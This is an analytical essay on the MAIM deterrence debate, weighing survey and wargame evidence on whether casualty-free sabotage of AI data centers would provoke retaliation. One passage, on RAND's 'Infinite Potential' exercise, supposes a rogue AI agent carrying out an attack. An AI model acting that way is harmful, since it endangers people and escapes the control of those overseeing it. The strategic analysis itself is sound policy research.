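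Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that under MAIM a state acts before its rival succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliating afterwards. The victim's reaction still matters, because a state that expects missiles in return for sabotaging a data center will hesitate to do it, and its rival may then ignore the threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends placing AI infrastructure far from population centers. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that sabotage at remote sites would kill fewer people and carry a lower risk of escalation. That advice assumes that deaths affect how hard the victim hits back.

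Critics think sabotage could escalate anyway. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the victim can deter the saboteur too. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data center to be even more dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), worries that American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing program, mistakenly conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and order sabotage that leads to retaliation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), also worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to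 superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and better communication would reduce them.

### The argument step by step

These writers argue mainly from strategy, but the surveys and wargames bear on one part of their dispute. The claim that casualty-free sabotage of a data center would draw little retaliation needs five things to be true:

1. The sabotage kills no one.
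2. People demand less retaliation when no one dies.
3. This holds even when the target is as costly and strategically important as an AI data center.
4. Officials share the public's restraint or follow it.
5. No other motive for retaliation takes the place of public demand.

If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, all five would be true only about a third of the time. They aren't fully independent, but an argument with five plausible steps can still be more likely wrong than right.

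#### 1. The sabotage kills no one

Sabotage that kills no one at a data center could still cause deaths elsewhere. Many data centers run services for outside customers, and if a hospital depends on one of them, an outage could delay treatment. People seem to hold attackers responsible for indirect deaths, such as the radiation deaths in Kreps and Das's experiment. But that scenario involved hundreds or thousands of deaths from an undisputed cause. If a few hospital patients died during an outage, it would be much harder to tell whether they would have died anyway.

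The best reply is that a data center used only to train AI models serves no patients, and sabotaging it is even less likely to hurt anyone if it is remote and has its own power supply. But the saboteur would have to know which data centers those are. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states learn to distinguish threatening projects from data centers that only run consumer services. Arnold doubts that the United States or China would do this both accurately and in time.

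It may also take a while to learn whether anyone died. Amazon, for instance, did not say whether the March 2026 strikes on its Gulf data centers had hurt anyone. Malware confined to a training run is very unlikely to kill anyone, while a strike on a building always carries some risk that a guard or technician is inside.

#### 2. People demand less retaliation when no one dies

Deaths make a large difference only to public demand for military force. Most Americans wanted sanctions even after attacks that killed no one, and many supported hacking back, so the public can still want considerable retaliation when no one dies.

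Air strikes are the response most likely to start a war between nuclear powers, and deaths affect public support for them more than for any other response. The surveys suggest that most people wouldn't want to answer casualty-free sabotage with air strikes, but they don't show that most people would want to leave it unanswered.

Another objection is that nearly all the evidence comes from the United States, Britain and Israel. MAIM is meant to work in both directions, so the Chinese public's reaction matters as much as the American public's. No published survey seems to have asked people in China how their government should respond to a cyberattack or to sabotage. The nearest evidence is an experiment in Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?*, which surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, Britain,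 Russia, China, India and Brazil. Respondents read about an invasion of another country and said whether they would support sending their own military to stop it. A formal alliance with the invaded country raised support, but by less in the non-Western countries outside NATO. The experiment shows that researchers can ask Chinese citizens about the use of force, and that their answers may differ from Americans', but it did not test how they would react to an attack on China.

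In the railway experiment, demand for retaliation differed much more between Israelis and the other two publics than between lethal and casualty-free attacks. Chinese demand could plausibly fall inside or outside the range of those three countries. Deaths would probably raise demand in China too, since they did in all three countries, but demand after a casualty-free attack could be very different. The Chinese government could also hide covert sabotage from its citizens more easily than an American government could, or publicize it if it wanted support for a harsh response.

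#### 3. This holds for a target like an AI data center

The cost of the target is a serious problem for the argument that casualty-free sabotage would go unanswered. Leal and Musgrave's respondents wanted as much retaliation for billions of dollars in damage as for several deaths, and Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that the hardware behind frontier AI costs billions. The public could therefore see sabotage that destroyed most of a large data center as something like a small deadly attack.

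The attack might also look like unprovoked aggression. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and launching missiles at a data center as "beyond the pale". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms will change as governments grasp what superintelligence could do. They think building it unilaterally could come to count as an act of war, and that states could then justify sabotage to audiences at home and abroad. That may be so, but the justification would have to persuade citizens of the country whose data center was hit, who have the least reason to accept it.

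The objection about cost has two replies. First, the equal demand for retaliation after financial losses and after deaths may mostly reflect support for hacking back. Second, the strategic value of a data center may matter less to citizens than to officials. Delaney argues that a decisive lead in AI is not a key priority for the American public, while avoiding nuclear war is, or would be if people thought about it more.

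Sabotage that causes greater financial losses probably raises public demand for sanctions and cyber retaliation, with a smaller effect on demand for bombing. This is a low-confidence estimate because no published survey experiment seems to have asked people how their government should respond to an attack on an AI data center.

#### 4. Officials share the public's restraint or follow it

Officials might retaliate even if the public doesn't demand it. If they believe that a six-month delay could leave their country permanently behind, the loss of a training run will look much worse to them than to most voters. Delaney thinks China could reasonably expect fierce retaliation for attacks on American AI projects, especially for strikes on US soil or if Washington had promised it in advance. He adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see an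 attack as more hostile than the attacker intended. Wildeford and Delaney note that opponents could portray a president who negotiated under threat of sabotage as weak and giving in to blackmail.

The experts in the US Naval War College games, however, never retaliated for large cyberattacks, although they knew who was responsible. Delaney also thinks the United States might hold back, because it would want to avoid a world war and China might offer to slow its own AI work in return. He gives a 70% chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the US alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then act, and about a 60% chance that the US would back down after serious Chinese sabotage. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM threats or attacks delay American AI by at least six months.

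The 60% figure is about whether the US would give up racing, not whether it would retaliate. A government could retaliate and also give up racing, for example by sanctioning China and then negotiating. It could also keep racing without retaliating, if its project survived the attack.

Low public demand for retaliation also doesn't necessarily keep leaders from retaliating. Tomz and colleagues found that public support for force encourages leaders to use it. For public opinion to hold leaders back, people would have to oppose retaliation and care enough to punish a leader for it. A survey question that measures only support for retaliation can't distinguish opposition from indifference.

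#### 5. No other motive takes the place of public demand

Governments also retaliate to deter further attacks, as Lin-Greenberg's drone teams wanted to do, and this motive doesn't depend on deaths or anger. A country whose AI project had just lost months of work would have a further reason to retaliate, because setting its rival back by the same amount would restore the balance between them if it couldn't recover the lost time.

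RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models this logic with game theory, starting from a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Both would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but sabotage is the better choice for each whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Repeating such a game often helps players cooperate, because each can punish the other for cheating. In this model, however, repetition adds to the instability, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Neither anger nor voters play any part in the result.

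Tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, the closest thing to a wargame on this question, had a similar result. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, reports that players representing the United States and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both projects but did not stop AI development in the exercises described. The essay calls this "obviously a limited sample," gives no counts, and doesn't compare sabotage that killed people with sabotage that did not. Still, players in these exercises usually answered casualty-free sabotage with more sabotage.

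Another exercise, in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, asked participants to advise the US president on how to respond to an attack in a "robot insurgency" scenario. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. An AI company that lost a training run might also struggle to identify the cause, which could be an engineering fault rather than an attack. In a race between two countries, however, the victim may not need much forensic evidence, because few states would have both the ability and the motive to destroy a leading AI project.

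The best reply to the objection about other motives is that a government can satisfy them by retaliating secretly, on a small scale and in kind, and the public may never hear of it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage of dangerous technology, including Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear program and American cyber operations against Iran and North Korea. These precedents are only somewhat reassuring, because Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States. Even so, Iran seems to have retaliated in cyberspace for Stuxnet. None of the cases shows how a country of equal strength would react.

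This last step is the weakest of the five if "unanswered" means no retaliation at all. If the word means no open military retaliation, the argument is much stronger, but it still depends on officials fearing that they will fall behind.

### Four attacks on the same data center

To make the predictions more specific, suppose the data center is in the United States, the country is at peace, and good evidence points to a hostile nuclear power. About three quarters of Americans would probably support sanctions after any of the four attacks below, since that share did after SolarWinds and a similar share did after Kreps and Das's bank theft. The table gives estimates of support for air strikes, which varies more. These estimates combine surveys with different wording and respondents, so they are informed guesses.

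| Attack | Support for air strikes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malware ruins a training run | 10–20% | Moderate |
| Saboteurs cut the power supply | 15–45%, depending on who else loses power | Very low |
| A drone strikes an empty hall | 20–40% | Low |
| The same strike kills two technicians | 35–55% | Moderate that it is higher than for the empty hall, low on the amount |

#### Malware that ruins a training run

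The estimate for malware rests on two results. Ten percent of Americans supported air strikes on Russian military targets after SolarWinds, and about 17% of Kreps and Das's respondents seem to have wanted them after the theft of billions in savings. Like these attacks, sabotage of a training run would be invisible and kill nobody. Unlike the SolarWinds hack, it would also destroy something, which could increase demand for retaliation. But *Refining MAIM* notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can restart or return to the last known good version, so the damage may be only a delay and a large bill.

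Doubt about who carried out the attack would further reduce demand for retaliation, though Americans might need little proof to blame China. The company might also choose not to disclose that hackers had ruined its model, and people can't demand retaliation for an attack they don't know about. The most likely official response is a covert cyber operation, perhaps followed months later by sanctions.

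#### A cut power supply

If only the data center lost power, most people would probably see the attack like other damage to company property, and demand for retaliation might be little higher than after a malware attack. If the surrounding towns lost power too, their outage would get most of the public's attention.

POLITICO's *Top NATO allies believe cyberattacks on hospitals are an act of war* (2026) reports that a majority of people surveyed in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Britain agreed that a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals or power grids is an act of war. Canadians agreed most, at 73%. The question didn't mention deaths, so many people evidently don't need a death toll to call a cyberattack an act of war.

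Poll respondents were asked what to call an attack, though, and someone can call it an act of war without wanting a war. The article contrasts the public's view with the restrained response of NATO governments. Respondents may also have assumed that patients would die, since the question mentioned hospitals as well as power grids. The estimate for this attack therefore covers a wide range, and we could probably learn more from the number of hospitals and homes that lost power than from the fact that the target was a data center.

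#### A drone strike on an empty hall

No experiment has tested an attack like this. One estimate of demand is about 30%, which adds the 13 points that separated conventional attacks from cyberattacks in Kreps and Schneider's experiment to the 17% who wanted air strikes after the bank theft. The 13-point gap may be larger or smaller when nobody dies. For comparison, 24% of voters wanted military action after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, but the drone cost less than a data center and was lost abroad.

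Lin-Greenberg's wargame suggests that planners would choose something short of strikes. They might choose strikes, though, if the staff had happened to leave ten minutes before the attack and it looked like attempted murder. Footage of a foreign drone burning a building in Virginia or Texas could also provoke a reaction that none of these studies has measured.

#### The same strike, with two technicians killed

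This attack differs from the strike on the empty hall only in that it kills people, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the deaths. Suppose 30% of people support air strikes when the hall is empty, and opinions are spread along a bell curve. In the railway experiment, seven deaths from a conventional attack shifted opinion by a seventh of a standard deviation, which would raise support here to about 35%. In Kreps and Das's experiment, hundreds or thousands of deaths shifted it by 0.7 standard deviations, which would raise support to about 57%.

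The upper figure is probably too high. Only 55% of Kreps and Schneider's respondents supported air strikes after a conventional attack that killed thousands, and two deaths should not produce more demand than that. The railway estimate is based on a more similar death toll but may be too low, because its score also counted cyber strikes. A figure near 40% seems reasonable.

Lin-Greenberg's wargame and the American air strikes after the contractor's death in Iraq suggest that deaths might change officials' minds more than the public's. But only 27% of the West Point cadets wanted to bomb Iran after its army had killed four Americans, and planners would presumably be even more reluctant to attack a nuclear power.

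A saboteur who plans to strike an empty data hall may still kill two technicians. If the chance of that is one in ten, anyone deciding whether to attack has to consider the response both with and without deaths.

### A data center in an allied country

Companies also build AI data centers abroad, and sabotage there raises a different question, which is whether Americans would want to retaliate on behalf of another country. *Public Opinion and Alliance Commitments in Cybersecurity* reports an experiment on this with 1,424 Americans in December 2022. Each read about a destructive cyberattack on a US ally. The scenario varied three things:

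- whether it mentioned that the United States and the ally had promised to defend each other
- whether the attack killed more than a hundred of the ally's citizens
- whether Russia had attacked Britain or China had attacked Japan.

Respondents then rated their support for a retaliatory cyberattack and for a conventional military operation on a six-point scale. The questions included a warning that the aggressor might respond with an equivalent strike on the United States, a risk that most other surveys leave out.

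Average support was 3.37 for retaliating with a cyberattack and 3.26 for retaliating with a conventional operation. Both are slightly below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, and the difference between them is small but statistically significant. Support for cyber retaliation was higher when the defense commitment was mentioned, and higher in the Russia–Britain scenario than in the China–Japan one. Neither factor had a significant effect on support for conventional retaliation.

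Deaths made no significant difference to either. With 1,424 respondents split into two groups, the standard error of a difference is about 0.08 points, so the study would probably have detected an effect as large as the 0.24 points that deaths added after a cyberattack in the railway experiment. The paper's interpretation is that people react strongly to deaths among their compatriots but not to deaths among an ally's citizens.

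That interpretation may be right, but the evidence is mixed. Lindsey Guenther and Paul Musgrave had earlier found that Americans were more willing to help a NATO ally after a cyberattack, especially one that caused casualties. The later experiment may have found no such effect because the warning about counterattacks led respondents to think about their own risk and pay less attention to foreign deaths.

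Among people who knew more about cybersecurity, deaths tended to lower support for a cyber reply, by about 0.74 points per unit of knowledge relative to the pattern without deaths. The average knowledge score was 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so a person one standard deviation above average would be about 0.18 points less supportive because of the deaths. More knowledgeable people may have found a cyberattack that killed a hundred people hard to believe, or worried more about what would follow it. The paper suggests that foreign policy professionals would resemble these respondents, but nobody has tested this on officials.

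The experiment suggests that if a data center in Japan or Britain were attacked, it would matter less to Americans whether anyone died than which country attacked which. It also suggests that Americans would be less eager to retaliate for a Chinese attack in Japan than for a Russian one in Britain, which matters because the MAIM debate is mostly about China. These results are nearly four years old, and relations between allies have worsened since. In *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack*, Smeltz attributes this to disputes over Greenland, Canada and the war in Iran. In *Americans are not giving up on NATO*, Hoff reports a 2026 poll that still found broad American support for the alliance.

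An American company's data center abroad doesn't closely match either kind of study, because it is on another country's land and its staff may come from anywhere. OODA Loop's *Iran hits Amazon data centres in jolt to Gulf AI drive* describes such sites in the Gulf as prominent symbols of American technological power that are hard to defend against air attack. The Gulf states were not part of the seven collective defense agreements that the United States had in 2022, so a president could not appeal to the kind of treaty promise that raised support in the experiment.

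### What low demand would do to deterrence

If the public does want little military retaliation for casualty-free sabotage, that is good news for supporters of MAIM. A state could disrupt a dangerous AI project without starting a war, and the victim's leaders could negotiate without facing public demands for revenge. The threat of sabotage would be easier to believe, so states might rarely need to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja describe early, limited sabotage as a way to show a rival that it has crossed a line, which works only if the rival takes it as a message and doesn't start a war.

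But the same low demand makes sabotage more tempting. Let q be the probability that a rival's project really is about to give it dominance, V the value of stopping or delaying it in that case, r the chance of severe retaliation and L the cost of that retaliation. Sabotage looks worthwhile when

qV > rL, which means q > rL / V.

In a made-up example where L is half of V, a state facing a 20% chance of severe retaliation should attack only if it thinks the project is at least 10% likely to be dangerous. If the chance of retaliation falls to 4%, the threshold falls to 2%, so the state should attack even if it thinks the project is 98% likely to be harmless. Arnold's worry about misread signals is therefore more serious when retaliation is less likely, because states would act on weaker evidence.

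Low-risk sabotage is also easier to repeat. If each attack has a 2% chance of leading to war and a state carries out 20 of them, the chance that at least one leads to war is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If each attack had a 10% chance and the state risked only two, the chance would be 19%. A lower risk per attack can therefore lead to a higher overall risk of war. The tabletop exercises in *Refining MAIM* involved the kind of steady, mutual sabotage that would add up in this way. The calculation also assumes that the risk per attack stays constant, but it could rise if repeated losses wear down the victim's patience, as Lin-Greenberg expects with drones.

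Which of these effects is larger depends on how many attacks states would make, which surveys can't measure. It also depends on the value of stopping the rival, which leaders may consider enormous if they believe what *Superintelligence Strategy* says about dominance. In that case, the threat of retaliation might not deter sabotage even if public demand were high, and low demand would add few attacks.

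Better defenses could push saboteurs toward deadlier methods. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Years of malware attacks would give companies strong reason to build those defenses. The saboteur would then have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing, so the public's relative leniency toward cyberattacks would no longer help.

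Delaney draws opposite recommendations from the two readings. Someone who wants MAIM to work could build data centers in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that a rival could see into projects and disrupt them without a strike. Someone who wants the United States to win the race could harden the data centers and commit the country to severe retaliation. Low public demand for retaliation makes such a commitment harder to believe at first, but once a president has made it publicly, voters may punish them for ignoring an attack, even if nobody died. Shandler's finding that people accept minor cyberattacks as fulfilling a threat suggests that a president could keep the promise with a fairly minor response.

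Some researchers would rather make the response to sabotage matter less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) argues that the United States should make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead in AI. A country that could lose a data center without losing its security would have less reason to retaliate, and its rivals would gain less from the attack. In the inequality above, this lowers V, so a saboteur would need stronger evidence of danger to attack, even if the chance of retaliation stayed the same.
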